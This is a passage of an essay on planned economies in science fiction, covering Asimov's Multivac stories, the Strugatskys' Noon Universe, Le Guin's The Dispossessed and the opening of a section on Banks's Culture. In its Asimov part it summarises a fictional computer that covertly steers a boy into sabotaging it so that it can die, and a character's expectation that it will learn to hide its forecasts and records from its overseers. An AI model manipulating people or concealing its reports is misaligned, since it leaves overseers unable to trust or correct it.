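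The danger was Manners's sixteen-year-old son, Ben, who had no separate file in Multivac because he was a minor. Nobody would tell the family what the crime was, so Ben went to a booth and asked how he could help his father. Multivac sent him to Washington with directions for getting past its guards to a lever, and told him to pull it when a light turned red. Pulling the lever would have burned out enough circuits to need a month of repairs. The guards caught him just in time.

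Othman works out that Multivac chose the family because Ben looked like a page who worked in the building. The forecast was the first step in the plot. Its figure of 12.3 percent depended on how officials responded, though they read it as the chance of something happening in Baltimore. Unlike Calvin's Machines, which made use of people's disobedience, Multivac relies on people doing what it tells them.

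Othman then asks it what it wants most, which nobody has asked it before, and it answers, "I want to die." He believes fifty years of other people's troubles have exhausted it. Asimov Reviews singles out the image of a computer saddled with the dark side of every human being. Asimov never explains how calculation could tire a machine, but the plot would work as well with any other desire its builders did not know about.

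People here have to protect the planner from itself, whereas the Machines of 1950 protected themselves from people. Othman's chief says that losing Multivac even briefly would bring down the government and the economy. Othman doesn't expect people to be able to protect it for long. This time Multivac could not avoid reporting the rising probability or recording what it told Ben, but Othman thinks it will learn to hide both with practice.

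### A coin in Swift's pocket

Mackenzie and the Baltimore official both assume that most of the data are true. "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) drops that assumption. Earth has beaten an alien enemy and everyone credits Multivac, but the three men most closely involved confess to one another. Henderson, who supplied the data, thought them unreliable and altered them by intuition. Jablonsky, who was responsible for the computer, knew it was not working properly and altered its results by intuition too. He called this "the bugger factor", as Freedman notes in *Dystopian Visions* (2024).

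Neither man felt able to report the problem. Swift, who made the decisions, tells them he received a "manmade interpretation of manmade data", as quoted in Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021). He ignored it and flipped a coin instead.

Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (2023) compares the story's structure to that of a joke. Earth's victory did not show that the computer, Multivac, worked, though the public took it as proof. If the war depended on ten decisions, each with one right answer out of two, coin tosses would give all the right answers once in 1,024 wars. Either Earth was extremely lucky or the decisions mattered less than everyone supposed. Multivac's goal of winning the war was unobjectionable. The failure began with the data and a faulty machine, and officials then concealed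 it.

### Bakst pulls the plug

"The Life and Times of Multivac" appeared in The New York Times Magazine on 5 January 1975, according to the Asimov Fandom wiki. Asimov (1976) introduces it as a way to make the question of man versus machine "stark and simple". In the story, catastrophes have killed all but five million people. Computers saved the survivors and merged into Multivac, which now runs the world through millions of robots and aims to make people happy.

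In *The Life and Times of Multivac* (Creative Computing, 1976), the survivors live long, safe lives. "We live worthlessly now", says Noreen, one of fourteen dissidents who call themselves the Congress. People may choose any work they like, but she complains that they can do so only if it is unimportant. Multivac prevents only acts, so people can say anything. When Simon Hines attacks one of its outlets, his former ally Ronald Bakst testifies against him. Hines loses his work permits for two years, and the Congress disowns Bakst.

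Bakst is in fact planning to destroy Multivac, and he needs its trust. Through his hobby of mathematical games, he believes he has proved that any such network, however much duplication it contains, has at least one point where interference will start a fatal chain of overloads. This would be false if it were only about wiring, since in a ring of computers, for example, any one can fail and the rest stay connected. Whether it is true of Multivac depends on how much spare capacity Multivac has to absorb the overloads.

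Bakst also needs to distract Multivac, so he asks for help with the combinations of human genes. Multivac objects that a cell has six billion genes (the real number is far smaller) with some fifty variants each. On those figures, the number of combinations would have more than ten billion digits. Bakst replies that it only needs to consider the more probable ones, and suggests using the answer to breed a more contented humanity that accepts Multivac without question. Multivac can think of nothing that would increase happiness more, and it gradually cuts its running of the world to a minimum to work on the problem. Bakst then walks up to the vital joint and pulls it apart.

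Bakst tricks the machine by exploiting the flaw that made Williamson's humanoids dangerous. Both planners pursue human contentment without distinguishing between improving people's lives and altering the people themselves. The humanoids alter rebels to make them content.

"I have given us our freedom", Bakst announces. The images of the fourteen Congress members stare at him in silence until he asks, "Isn't that what you want?" Noreen had argued that people could run the farms, mines and factories well enough themselves, and would get better with practice. Now they will have to, because Multivac is beyond repair. Bakst has also decided for five million people without asking any of them, much as Multivac used to. He could hardly have held a vote, since Multivac tolerated the Congress only as long as it did nothing but talk.

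Calvin's case for trusting the Machines in 1950 assumed sound data and planners that wanted nothing for themselves. Asimov dropped both assumptions within about a decade, while Williamson and Vonnegut showed that a planner could meet its goal and still make people miserable. Byerley had worried that people could no longer overrule the Machines. In the later stories, Bakst does overrule Multivac, but only by destroying it, and the Congress has never had a chance to practise running even one of its farms.

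## The Strugatskys' communist future without a visible planner (1961 to 1986)

While Asimov was having second thoughts about Multivac, the Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky were describing a planned economy in which it is hard to find a planner. Arkady translated from Japanese and English, and Boris, the younger, worked as a computer mathematician at the Pulkovo observatory near Leningrad. They began to publish during the Thaw, the years of relative openness after Stalin's death in 1953. In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev's Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to largely build communism by 1980. Many Soviet readers could expect to live under it, so they had good reason to wonder what it would be like.

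Ivan Efremov, a palaeontologist, had already imagined a communist Earth in the far future in his novel *Andromeda* (1957). Sergeev's *Homo novus* (2024) explains the book as a response to the spiritual demands of Thaw society. Efremov's Earth has a visible planner, an Economic Council, and both its citizens and its projects are grand. The critic Darko Suvin calls its leaders monolithic in *On the Strugatsky Brothers*. In a 1962 talk, the Strugatskys warned writers against reducing the people of the future to a scheme. According to the encyclopedia article *Strugatsky's high theory of upbringing*, the philosopher R. Fofanov takes this as a dig at Efremov.

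### No money and no police

The brothers' own answer, *Noon: 22nd Century*, came out as a book in 1962 and had grown to twenty linked stories by 1967. It gave its name to the Noon Universe, the setting of about a dozen of their books. In its future, socialism has won everywhere and people have given up money. Robots do the routine work, and an automated delivery service brings goods to the door. A World Council of scientists, doctors and teachers guides the planet and has no police to enforce its decisions. The heroes are young explorers and researchers, sometimes vain or tired, whose conflicts the Strugatskys described as "between the good and the better".

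The stories don't show how the World Council finds out what people need or decides what to produce. Bogdanov told his readers how many hours of labour the Martian clothing industry lacked, but the Strugatskys give no such figures for Earth. They left them out on purpose, arguing in their 1962 talk that the organisation and technology of the future could only be the background to a story, because literature is about people.

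They also argued that economics would matter less. Science and industry could now, for the first time in history, meet everyone's material needs, and the main obstacle was unfair distribution. Material desires have a limit, but the desire for knowledge grows as people learn, so people who had enough of everything would keep working because they would want interesting work most.

If this is right, a planner needs no wages to get people to work and no rationing to stop them taking too much. But the Strugatskys did not think plenty would be enough, and in 1965 they published two novels about what might happen if it were the only goal. In the comic *Monday Begins on Saturday*, a quack scientist named Vybegallo tries to create a happy Universal Consumer, and his colleagues have to destroy the prototype before it consumes the universe. *Predatory Things of Our Times* is set in a rich country where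 people have all the goods they want and become addicted to stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. Suvin finds that book too vague to work as political criticism, but it makes clear why the Strugatskys wanted more than material plenty.

Some readers would still like to live in the Noon Universe. Leon Rozanov, in *Sci-Fi, Utopias and Socialism*, a talk to a socialist summer school, calls it more coherent and credible than other utopias. He complains that the others depend on meetings that might suit a town but not a planet, and that the community in B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* has guardians who are supposedly wiser than everyone else. But he also says that councils of leading scientists provide "guidance and rules of functioning" for the Noon Universe, a role that seems similar to that of Skinner's guardians. He accepts the councils because he believes the citizens are responsible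 enough to settle disputes by evidence, so his argument for the system rests mostly on how it brings up children.

### Teachers in place of planners

Boris Strugatsky later named this the High Theory of Upbringing. Highly skilled professionals raise children in boarding schools. Each child's Teacher must discover and develop the child's main talent, and stop parents from passing on the bad habits they learned in a worse world.

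Arkady had held a version of this view since 1948, when, at 23, he wrote in a letter that family upbringing was "unacceptably random". The idea was less eccentric then than it may sound now. Khrushchev's government opened boarding schools in the 1950s, hoping they would produce the ideal people of the future.

In "Malefactors", one of the *Noon* stories, four boys at a boarding school in Anyudin plot to run away to Venus. Their Teacher knows the boys' habits and how they spend their free time. He may enter their room at any hour, though he rarely does, and he mostly guides them indirectly. The boys love and respect him and regard lying to a Teacher as about the worst thing a person can do.

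Like Williamson's humanoids, the Teachers alter people to suit the society, but they start when people are too young to object. The Anyudin method is far kinder than surgery, and the boys seem to thrive on it. But someone brought up from early childhood to love creative work can't easily tell whether he would otherwise have chosen it. Even if the Teachers had instilled the wrong wants, their former pupils would be content, so a survey of them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

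In these stories, the Strugatskys hardly consider who might correct the Teachers or where enough of them would come from. If Earth had two billion children and each Teacher looked after ten, it would need 200 million Teachers, all recruited from people who are free to explore Venus instead. Bogdanov's Martians would have posted the shortage in a table, whereas people in the Noon Universe apparently just see what is needed and do it.

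The brothers expected human beings to improve enough to make this possible. They told a meeting of science fiction writers in 1964 that talents considered exceptional two hundred years earlier had become normal, and that in another two or three hundred years most people would be like the best people of 1964. The stories take this improvement for granted. The brothers' biographer Ant Skalandis admires the High Theory as an artistic image, but says that as a theory it did not advance at all between 1948 and 1984. Even the age at which children leave home remained unclear. Arkady proposed five in 1948, and Boris, answering readers' questions online decades later, said one.

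### A queue for ulmotrons

*Far Rainbow* (1963) tests the argument from abundance. Rainbow is a small planet that Earth has handed over to physicists. Their experiments need devices called ulmotrons, but there are too few, so the physicists queue for them and quarrel over who should get them. They want ulmotrons because they love their work, as their Teachers intended, not because they are greedy in the ordinary sense.

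The Strugatskys had said that the more people learn, the more they want to know, but research takes equipment. Suppose that ten laboratories want three ulmotrons each and a ship brings twelve, leaving them eighteen short. The next ship brings twenty-four, but the experiments have gone so well that each laboratory now wants six, and they are thirty-six short. A society that could give everyone coats and bread might therefore always be short of scientific equipment, and the shortage might get worse as its citizens became more like the Strugatskys' ideal.

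Being good doesn't help people decide which laboratory should come first. Each team believes in its own experiment, and the physicists have no prices to compare their claims by. The planet's director has to decide while people plead with him from all sides. This makes him a planner, though he seems to have no formula and little time to think.

The experiments then set off a destructive Wave that sweeps in from both poles. The only starship on Rainbow is too small to take everyone, which creates another allocation problem. The captain gives the places to the children and stays behind. Almost everyone accepts this, which is the best evidence in the book that the upbringing works. But Robert Sklyarov, a young physicist who has to choose between saving the woman he loves and saving the children in her care, saves the woman. Suvin reads the story as a parable about the sacrifices made for knowledge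 and progress, above all in Soviet history.

*Far Rainbow* also introduces people who don't fit in. The Strugatskys imagined that under communism the great majority would be creative and the rest would include "poor fellows" with unusable talents, such as a genius at sharpening stone spear tips or a born torturer. The critic I. Vasyuchenko objected to the disdain he saw in their books for anyone who is not "a fighter on the front lines". A planner who values people for their creative work has no obvious reason to value those who can't do any. This problem is easy to miss on Earth, where there is plenty for everyone, but it becomes clear when someone has to allocate places on a ship.

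### The Massachusetts Machine

*Beetle in the Anthill* (1979) briefly gives one reason why the Noon Universe might have no machine planner. Engineers once built the Massachusetts Machine, a computer that could develop by itself. Its behaviour alarmed them, and they shut it down soon after starting it.

Bakst had to trick and wreck Multivac, but here people only have to switch the machine off, because nobody depends on it yet. They never learn whether it would have become another Multivac or shared out the ulmotrons fairly. The Strugatskys give the incident only a few lines, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that this society could have had a machine planner and was too frightened to keep one.

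The rest of the novel is about the same kind of fear, directed at a man. Its narrator, Maxim Kammerer, works for COMCON-2, which monitors dangerous research and other threats to Earth. His superior orders him to find Lev Abalkin, who has left his post on the planet Saraksh without permission and, according to the publisher's summary of *Beetle in the Anthill*, ignored a demand to register on Earth. Abalkin grew from an embryo left by the Wanderers, an ancient and powerful civilisation. COMCON-2 fears that they may have programmed him without his knowledge. In the end Kammerer's superior shoots Abalkin.

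Earth, which had no police in *Noon*, now has a secret service that hides Abalkin's origin from him all his life and then kills him on a suspicion. Nobody ever learns whether he was dangerous. The encyclopedia article *Arkady and Boris Strugatsky* describes a gradual shift in the brothers' communism towards expansion into space and the social control that goes with it. Another possibility is that the control was always there, in the gentler form of a Teacher who could walk in at any hour, and that the brothers came to see it differently.

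### Planning another planet's history

Abalkin was a *Progressor*, an agent whom Earth sends to secretly steer a less developed society towards a better future. The Strugatskys adopted the word in their later books, but readers also apply it to Anton, the hero of *Hard to Be a God* (1964). Anton works for Earth's Institute of Experimental History and lives in the kingdom of Arkanar, disguised as the nobleman Don Rumata. Arkanar is on a planet that resembles medieval Europe and Japan.

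Like any planner, the Institute needs a model, and its Basic Theory of Feudalism predicts slow, steady progress for Arkanar. Instead, the first minister, Don Reba, begins killing the kingdom's poets, doctors and scientists. Rumata rescues those he can, but his orders forbid him to overthrow Reba, and his colleagues are slow to accept that the theory has failed. The book is about whether Rumata should take over the kingdom, which his weapons would let him do in an afternoon.

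Rumata discusses this indirectly with Budakh, a learned doctor he has saved. He asks what Budakh would advise a god to do for mankind.

1. Budakh would give people plenty of food, clothing and shelter. Rumata replies that the strong would take it from the weak.
2. He would punish the cruel. Then, says Rumata, the strongest of the weak would take their place.
3. He would give people so much that nobody needed to take anything from anyone. They would stop working, Rumata says, and live like the god's pets.
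4. He would make them love work and knowledge above everything else. Rumata admits that he has thought of this, but doubts that it is right to take away a people's history and give them another. It would amount to wiping out mankind and putting a different one in its place.
5. Then leave us alone, says Budakh, and let us go our own way. Rumata answers that his pity won't let him.

The first and third steps deal with distribution and incentives, as planned economies usually do. The fourth is the High Theory of Upbringing. Rumata is unwilling to do to Arkanar roughly what the Teachers do on Earth with every generation of children. He might reply that Earth chose its own schools, whereas nobody in Arkanar has asked for him. That difference matters for the adults who set up the schools, but the children in them had no choice either.

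Rumata turns down Budakh and also the rebel leader Arata, who asks him for weapons to free the peasants. Suvin explains the refusal by arguing that outsiders cannot free a people without setting up a new benevolent dictatorship, so the visitors are morally obliged to act but cannot succeed. Rumata's restraint also lets Reba go on killing while the Institute observes. Rumata has rejected every systematic plan for Arkanar, but when Reba's men kill the woman he loves, he cuts his way to the palace with his swords, and this massacre is his only large intervention there.

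The Paris Review's *(Give Me That) Old-Time Socialist Utopia* (2015) connects the book's darker mood with the end of the Thaw, as Khrushchev fell from power the year it appeared. Suvin points out borrowings from Nazi Germany and from Stalin's terror, including a "doctors' plot" and staged confessions. He wrote most of his essay in the 1970s and has since said that he held some things back to avoid harming the Strugatskys. The Soviet setting matters to the argument about planning because Arkanar's rulers are dragging their society backwards when, according to a theory, it must be moving forward. Banks later gave his Culture an agency for such work, called Contact, and treats its record much more hopefully.

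### Earth's turn

In *The Time Wanderers* (1985 to 1986), the Strugatskys reversed the situation. Strange incidents on Earth make COMCON-2 suspect that the Wanderers are secretly using Progressors of their own to improve humanity. Kammerer assigns the investigation to Toivo Glumov, a former Progressor.

Glumov's wife can't see why he is so hostile to beings who probably mean well. He tells her that nobody expects the Wanderers to do evil, and that he is afraid they will do good as they understand it. He spent three years on another planet doing nothing but good, and the people there hated him for it. His complaint is the same as Byerley's about the Machines, but Glumov has done a similar job himself. It doesn't depend on the Wanderers having bad motives. As a Progressor he never asked the natives what they wanted, and he assumes the Wanderers won't ask him either.

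He turns out to be wrong about the culprits. They are the Ludens, people born on Earth with an ability that most humans lack, who have been using the incidents to find and recruit others like themselves. They don't want to govern humanity and have largely lost interest in it, though people had feared a planner with the wrong idea of what was good for them. Glumov finds that he is potentially a Luden. He becomes one, against his earlier convictions, and drifts away from his wife and friends.

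Barrón Ruiz de la Cuesta (2024), in *Los hermanos Strugatski*, sees the Ludens as an image of the brothers' moral conflict. He also finds in their work a growing doubt about changing history on purpose, since the results always differ from the intentions. The encyclopedia article on the brothers traces the split to *Far Rainbow*, after which they came to believe that humanity would divide into unequal groups, not all fit for the bright future, which the High Theory was supposed to open to everyone.

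The Strugatskys' later comments are mixed. Boris continued to describe the Noon Universe as a world where he and his brother would love to live, supported by friendship, love and work, and said, "We could not imagine anything better than that". He was much more critical of their first novel, *The Country of Crimson Clouds* (1959), in which he found a sincere wish for good but no idea of what good was. In *Burdened with Evil* (1988), their last novel together, they concluded that one great Teacher can't steer a society by knowledge and conviction alone, or protect his achievements from later distortion, though he can't help trying. They had also stopped believing that people must give up private property before they could become better.

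### Progressors in Russia

The Strugatskys were very widely read in the Soviet Union. The Paris Review reports that in a 1967 poll, four of the country's ten favourite works of science fiction were theirs, with *Hard to Be a God* in first place. According to Taran's *The Vanishing Atlantis of the Strugatsky Brothers* (2011), the cosmonaut Georgy Grechko took that book on his first space flight. Sources disagree about how long the brothers' popularity lasted. Barrón Ruiz de la Cuesta writes that it ended with the Soviet Union, because readers saw them as Soviet authors writing about Soviet problems, but Gomel's *The Poetics of Censorship* (1995) refers to their "continuing popularity" in Russia four years later.

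The books were popular, but that doesn't show that anyone governed by them. The most careful case for political influence is Tereshchenko's *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction* (2024). He reads the Progressor as a picture of the educated class and its relations with both the rulers and the masses. He argues that dissidents and party officials took ideas from science fiction, put them into the language of political science, and helped to shape the vocabulary of Perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the late 1980s. One of the people he discusses is Georgy Shakhnazarov, who became an aide to Gorbachev. Tereshchenko claims only that the fiction was one factor among many. The idea he traces is pluralism, meaning how to live peacefully with others whom one can't understand or control. He doesn't claim that anyone learned economic planning from the Strugatskys.

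Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's economic reforms in 1992, was Arkady Strugatsky's son-in-law, though he did not try to abolish money as the Strugatskys' fictional future had. The market reformers of the 1990s can be compared to Progressors, since they were a small, highly educated group rapidly changing a whole society for what they took to be its good, and many Russians resented it. But there seems to be no good evidence that the reformers made this comparison themselves, such as a speech, letter or memoir, preferably from the time, in which one of them used the image to explain what he was doing. Gaidar's marriage is not enough to show that he saw his work this way.

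The evidence on later officials is equally thin. In 2022 a research institute under Russia's Ministry of Culture published Chernyakhovskaya's *The "Big Three" of Soviet Literary Futurology*, which draws ideas about cultural sovereignty and the ideals of the future from Efremov, the Strugatskys and their contemporary Alexander Kazantsev. This shows that a state institute thought the novels worth studying for political ideas, but not that any minister regards himself as a Progressor.

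## Computers and informal power in Le Guin's The Dispossessed (1974)

The Strugatskys described a planned economy without describing its planner. In *The Dispossessed* (1974), the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin put the planners' computers in the middle of the main city but gave them no authority over anyone. People in the book still end up in jobs they never wanted, and at least one has a breakdown.

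The novel, subtitled *An Ambiguous Utopia*, is set on Urras, a fertile world that has rich nations with deep class divisions, and on its dry moon, Anarres. The people of Anarres descend from anarchists who left Urras to live by the ideas of a revolutionary named Odo. In a note to *The Day Before the Revolution*, a short story about Odo, Le Guin wrote that Odonianism is anarchism, but not terrorism or the free-market libertarianism of the far right. The main character, Shevek, a physicist from Anarres, visits Urras and has to explain to his puzzled hosts how his society works.

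### Work without wages

Anarres has no money, government or law. People take what they want from a depository, eat in common dining halls and work in *syndicates*, self-governing groups that each do one kind of job, such as mining or printing. Syndicates in the same line of work form federatives, and the transport workers' federative is the largest.

Production and Distribution Coordination, or PDC, coordinates all this. Its members are volunteers picked by lot, who train for a year, serve for four and then leave. Anyone can attend a meeting, and people whose syndicate has a stake in the question can vote. Shevek tells his hosts that PDC's members "do not govern persons; they administer production". The Division of Labour office, or Divlab, which is probably part of PDC, matches people with jobs.

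Le Guin doesn't explain how PDC decides which town gets the next load of grain. *Le Guin, Ursula. The Dispossessed* (2016), a blog post signed JLW, pieces together an answer from hints in the novel. Local committees report what their people need, PDC decides how to share out whatever is scarce, and the syndicates act on its decisions, perhaps with a computer's help. This account is plausible, but Le Guin never gives a unit in which PDC could compare iron with hours of labour, so Mises's railway problem remains.

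Le Guin is much clearer about unpleasant work. A local committee keeps a rota and can ask anyone to help with this work one day in ten. Dangerous jobs, such as those in the mercury mines, normally last half a year. A mine with 1,000 places therefore needs 2,000 people a year, many of whom are still learning. Shevek admits that this is inefficient but can't see what else to do.

Odo planned a network of communities that would exchange goods with no capital or other centre, but she had the fertile land of Urras in mind. Few towns on Anarres could support themselves, so somebody had to keep track of what each could send the others. The settlers put the computers and the central offices of the main federatives in the city of Abbenay. They knew the risk, and Le Guin writes that the "unavoidable centralization was a lasting threat, to be countered by lasting vigilance".

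Stainforth and Walton's *Computing Utopia* observes that Le Guin barely mentions these computers and does not treat them as a single mind. Besides their work in the economy, the computers give each baby a random name that nobody else alive has. Shevek thinks nothing could be more personal. But when he was young, a man named Shevet, tired of people mixing them up, knocked him down.

### A job near Takver

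Shevek's attempt to rejoin his partner, Takver, during a drought is a good example of how a posting works.

1. Divlab holds files on every job in progress, every position open and every worker wanted, with the priority of each.
2. Shevek comes back to Abbenay from emergency work and learns that Takver has gone with their baby to a laboratory in the northeast. He goes to Divlab and asks for a job near her.
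3. The clerk searches the files for the whole moon in under five minutes.
4. There is nothing for him there, though elsewhere "the options were endless".
5. He is free to turn them all down. A posting is "not an order", and he could live anywhere on free meals without working. But he takes emergency work in another region, and he and Takver are apart for about four years.

Nobody forces him to go, but he has grown up believing that he should work where people need him, and that living with a partner is "a choice that could be made only within the larger choice". Salas, an avant-garde composer, does refuse a posting. Divlab has no work for him as a composer, so he turns down a job as a music teacher and does manual labour instead. Divlab's offers, like Bogdanov's labour tables, are not binding, but Salas can choose only among the jobs that somebody has put in the files.

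### Sabul's signature and Tirin's road crew

*Informal power* comes from reputation, habit or control of access rather than from holding an office. Sabul, a senior physicist in Abbenay, has a lot of it. He is a mediocre scientist, but Shevek needs Sabul's approval to publish his own work, and gets it only by sharing the credit. EBSCO's *The Dispossessed by Ursula K. Le Guin* describes this as plagiarism.

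Shevek's friend Bedap asks where Sabul gets such power on a world without bosses. LitCharts' *The Dispossessed* quotes his answer: "Public opinion! That's the power structure he's part of, and knows how to use." Bedap argues more broadly that cooperation on Anarres has turned into obedience. An essay in The New Atlantis says Le Guin makes clear in this speech that the inequalities the settlers fled have quietly come back.

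Bedap is only partly right about Sabul, since few Anarresti can have an opinion about the physics of time. Sabul's power depends more on his control over what gets printed, which other people are used to leaving to him. Soviet managers dealt with a similar kind of informal power, as they often got their supplies through favours and fixers. Anyone on Anarres can get round Sabul by starting a syndicate. Shevek eventually starts one with his friends to print his work, but only after years of putting up with Sabul.

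Tirin, another friend, fares far worse. He writes a play that offends people, and their criticism makes him bitter. He has qualified as a mathematics instructor and asks for a posting, but Divlab sends him to a road repair crew in a remote settlement. "He protested it as an error, but the Divlab computers repeated it", Bedap says.

The repetition proves very little. Suppose a program fills one teaching job and one road job by choosing the assignment with the highest total suitability score. Tirin scores 9 for teaching and 4 for roads, and a second worker scores 6 for teaching and 5 for roads. If Tirin teaches, the total is 9 + 5 = 14. If he mends roads, it is 6 + 4 = 10, so the program assigns him to teach. If someone who hated the play then lowers his teaching score from 9 to 4, the total with Tirin as teacher falls to 9, which is less than 10, and the program assigns him to the roads. However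 often he protests, every new run will give the same result until somebody changes the 4.

Le Guin doesn't reveal what was in Tirin's file. Bedap, who tells the story, has a grievance of his own, and a real shortage of road workers could explain one bad posting. Still, the episode shows what sets her book apart from Asimov's and Vonnegut's. Divlab's computers have no secret goal and can't compel anyone, yet they don't keep Anarres free, because people can manipulate the program's input and treat its output as a duty. Tirin could have refused the road crew. When he later ends up in an asylum, Shevek insists that people go there only at their own request, but Bedap doesn't believe Tirin asked to go.

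### The centre, the drought and the neighbours

The settlers expected trouble from the centre, and the novel partly supports them. PDC handles long-distance calls and coordinates the mail. Bedap suspects that people behind the scenes run it. Shevek dismisses this as paranoia, pointing to the lottery and the four-year term limit, but he concedes that some members stay on as advisers without a vote. This weakens his case more than he thinks, because if no voting member has served for more than four years, an adviser who has been there for twenty may be the only person in the room who remembers why a rule exists.

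Yet much of the pressure in the book comes from elsewhere. According to LitCharts, Takver's colleagues at the laboratory, far from Abbenay, press her to leave her daughter in a nursery and concentrate on her work. When she refuses, they call her a "propertarian", the local insult for someone who clings to possessions. Abbenay matters to Sabul's career mainly because the leading physics institute is there, and a writer rejected by one institute has few others to try.

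Scarcity explains the separation of Shevek and Takver better than the centre does. Divlab tries to keep couples together but can't always do so when it has to move many workers quickly. During the drought, whole regions are close to famine, and the transport workers, who normally cope well, have too few vehicles and drivers. When Shevek complains that everyone now obeys, Takver answers, "Only since the drought." She says there was less than half as much posting before it. By her account, people found work where they wanted it and then registered with Divlab, which mostly placed those who had asked for general labour.

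But her answer doesn't cover what happened before the drought. Sabul was already claiming a share of Shevek's work, and Tirin had already gone to work on the roads. LitCharts also describes how Shevek's family was separated when he was a baby. His mother, Rulag, took a posting to Abbenay as an engineer, and his father had to put him in a nursery full-time. The drought therefore made an existing habit worse. That habit may have come from the moon's permanent poverty, which Le Guin never removes, so the novel doesn't show how the Anarresti would behave if they were rich.

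Most of the informal power in the novel comes from the neighbours' opinion. It lets Takver's colleagues hurt her with a word and leads people to accept postings they could refuse. It also affects how people send letters. No law forbids sealing them, but people leave them open because they feel they have no right to make someone carry a message that the carrier can't read. Late in the book, Shevek and Rulag clash at a PDC meeting over his proposal to go to Urras. According to LitCharts' *Chapter 12*, he maintains that nobody has the right to stop him. PDC has no means of stopping him, but an angry crowd tries to and nearly kills him on his way to the ship.

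Anarres can't simply do without this social pressure, because it is also much of the reason people work. Shevek boasts to his hosts on Urras that where there is no money, the opinion of the neighbours becomes "a very mighty force". Before he left Anarres, he had told Takver that people there feared this same opinion more than they respected their own freedom. If it were too weak to bother Tirin, it might not get enough people to work in the mercury mines.

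### Freeman on groups without structure

The American feminist Jo Freeman found something similar in real organisations. In the early 1970s, many women's liberation groups tried to do without leaders or formal structure, in reaction against a society that they thought had too much of both. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman argued that no group can be structureless, because one without a formal structure still develops an informal one, which becomes the basis for an elite. The idea of structurelessness then hides the elite's power, and Freeman added that its strongest advocates are usually the most powerful members, whether or not they realise they have power. The blog post *In Grudging Defense of Structure* quotes this last passage.

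This describes Sabul well, but it fits the rest of Anarres less closely. PDC has a good deal of formal structure, with its lottery, fixed terms and open meetings. And the young Shevek, who has almost no power, is the one who most firmly denies that anyone holds power behind the scenes.

Freeman wanted the rules of decision-making to be explicit and open to everyone. She didn't expect this to abolish informal power, but in a passage reprinted in FLOSS Manuals' *Collaborative Futures*, she explains that it keeps the informal structure from dominating and gives people a means of attacking it. If the physicists on Anarres had required three readers, drawn by lot, to judge each manuscript and publish their reasons, Sabul would have found it much harder to put his name on Shevek's book. This rule would have done little for Tirin, whose audience disliked his play and was entitled to say so. Some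 feminists, including Cathy Levine, thought Freeman's structures would bring back stifling bureaucracy, which Bedap already complains of in PDC.

### Too hard on Anarres, or too easy

Brians (2016), in *Study Materials*, notes that early readers admired Anarres, while some later ones see a nightmare. A contemporary review, reprinted in Book Marks' *No Universal Prescription for Utopia*, found the society plausible and likable even though something had plainly gone wrong with it. Zinchenko (2017), in the undergraduate thesis *Unusual Treatment of Communism in The Dispossessed by Ursula K Le Guin*, reads the novel as a favourable picture of communism, which was unusual in Cold War America. She compares Shevek's dormitory and its cleaning duty with those in *Devchata*, a 1961 Soviet film comedy.

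Some anarchists think Le Guin treated anarchism unfairly by setting her anarchist society in a desert. AnarchoWinter opened a discussion of the book, *The Dispossessed (Anarres and Odonian Anarchism)*, on the anarchist site libcom in 2018. One reader there objects that scarcity severely limits how anyone can imagine anarchism working. Another likes the book because scarcity tests the idea. A third replies that bureaucracy and conformity could appear in any society, rich or poor. Jaeckle (2009), in *Embodied Anarchy in Ursula K. Le Guin's The Dispossessed*, treats crisis, fear and the desire for power as separate threats to Anarres, and concludes that anarchy survives them as the best political option. But Jaeckle warns that extreme scarcity can force people to compromise their freedom, and that a society struggling to survive has little chance to realise its potential.

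Stainforth and Walton doubt that scarcity on Anarres is caused only by climate. They argue that the Anarresti are also troubled by having too much, and use social pressure to reduce the desire for more. When Shevek grows fond of an orange blanket, Bedap teases him that nobody needs orange. Planning is easier when people want less, but a planner can't tell from modest requests whether people are content or embarrassed to ask for more.

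Other readers think Le Guin was too easy on Anarres. One contributor to the libcom thread denies that the moon is anarchist, calling it a bureaucratic corporation that ships raw materials to Urras in exchange for advanced goods. The trade is in the novel, but the idea that bureaucrats run everything is mostly Bedap's suspicion. Lewis Call's *Postmodern Anarchism in the Novels of Ursula K. Le Guin* reports, with some disbelief, that the critic Tom Moylan in 1986 found the book stuck in a series of binary oppositions. Stainforth and Walton complain more narrowly that Le Guin relies too heavily on the contrast between centralisation and decentralisation, and so doesn't fully recognise that control can also work through many dispersed points. Their criticism is fair to the passages about Abbenay, but less so to the scenes at Takver's laboratory, where nobody at the centre has asked her colleagues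 to do anything.

An Anarchist FAQ answers the charge that a society like this would crush individuality. It says that people on Anarres have as much privacy as they like, and attributes their communal way of life to the desert. It accepts that social pressure can be oppressive, and notes that many anarchists have said so and suggested ways to resist it. Le Guin seems to suggest that resistance comes from people like Shevek. Bierman (1975), in *Ambiguity in Utopia*, argues that a utopia gives a special responsibility to anyone who knows something the others don't, and also isolates that person. Shevek accepts both the responsibility and the isolation when he leaves for Urras against the wishes of most of his neighbours. The novel ends as his ship is about to land back on Anarres, before he learns how they will receive him.

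## How Banks's Culture runs without money (1987 to 2012)

Unlike Le Guin's Anarres, which is poor, the utopia imagined by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) is about as rich as any society in fiction. The Culture is a civilisation of some thirty trillion people, most of whom live in artificial habitats scattered through the galaxy. It also includes artificial intelligences, the most powerful of which are called *Minds*. Banks wrote ten books about the Culture, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012).

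Most of the novels follow spies, mercenaries and misfits at the Culture's edges, so readers only glimpse its economy. Banks explains it more fully in the essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), which describes the society's factories, voting and funerals. His friend Ken MacLeod, also a novelist, posted the essay to an internet newsgroup that August.

### Hollow mountains full of factories

The Culture is a *post-scarcity* society, where ordinary goods are so plentiful that nobody has to ration or price them. Most of its people live on Orbitals, bracelet-shaped habitats about ten million kilometres around, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people. By Banks's figures, the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals. Thirty trillion people would fill 600, so two-fifths of the Earth's matter would be enough to house everyone. The Culture doesn't need to use a planet, because the comets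 and asteroids around an average star nearly always supply enough material for at least one Orbital.

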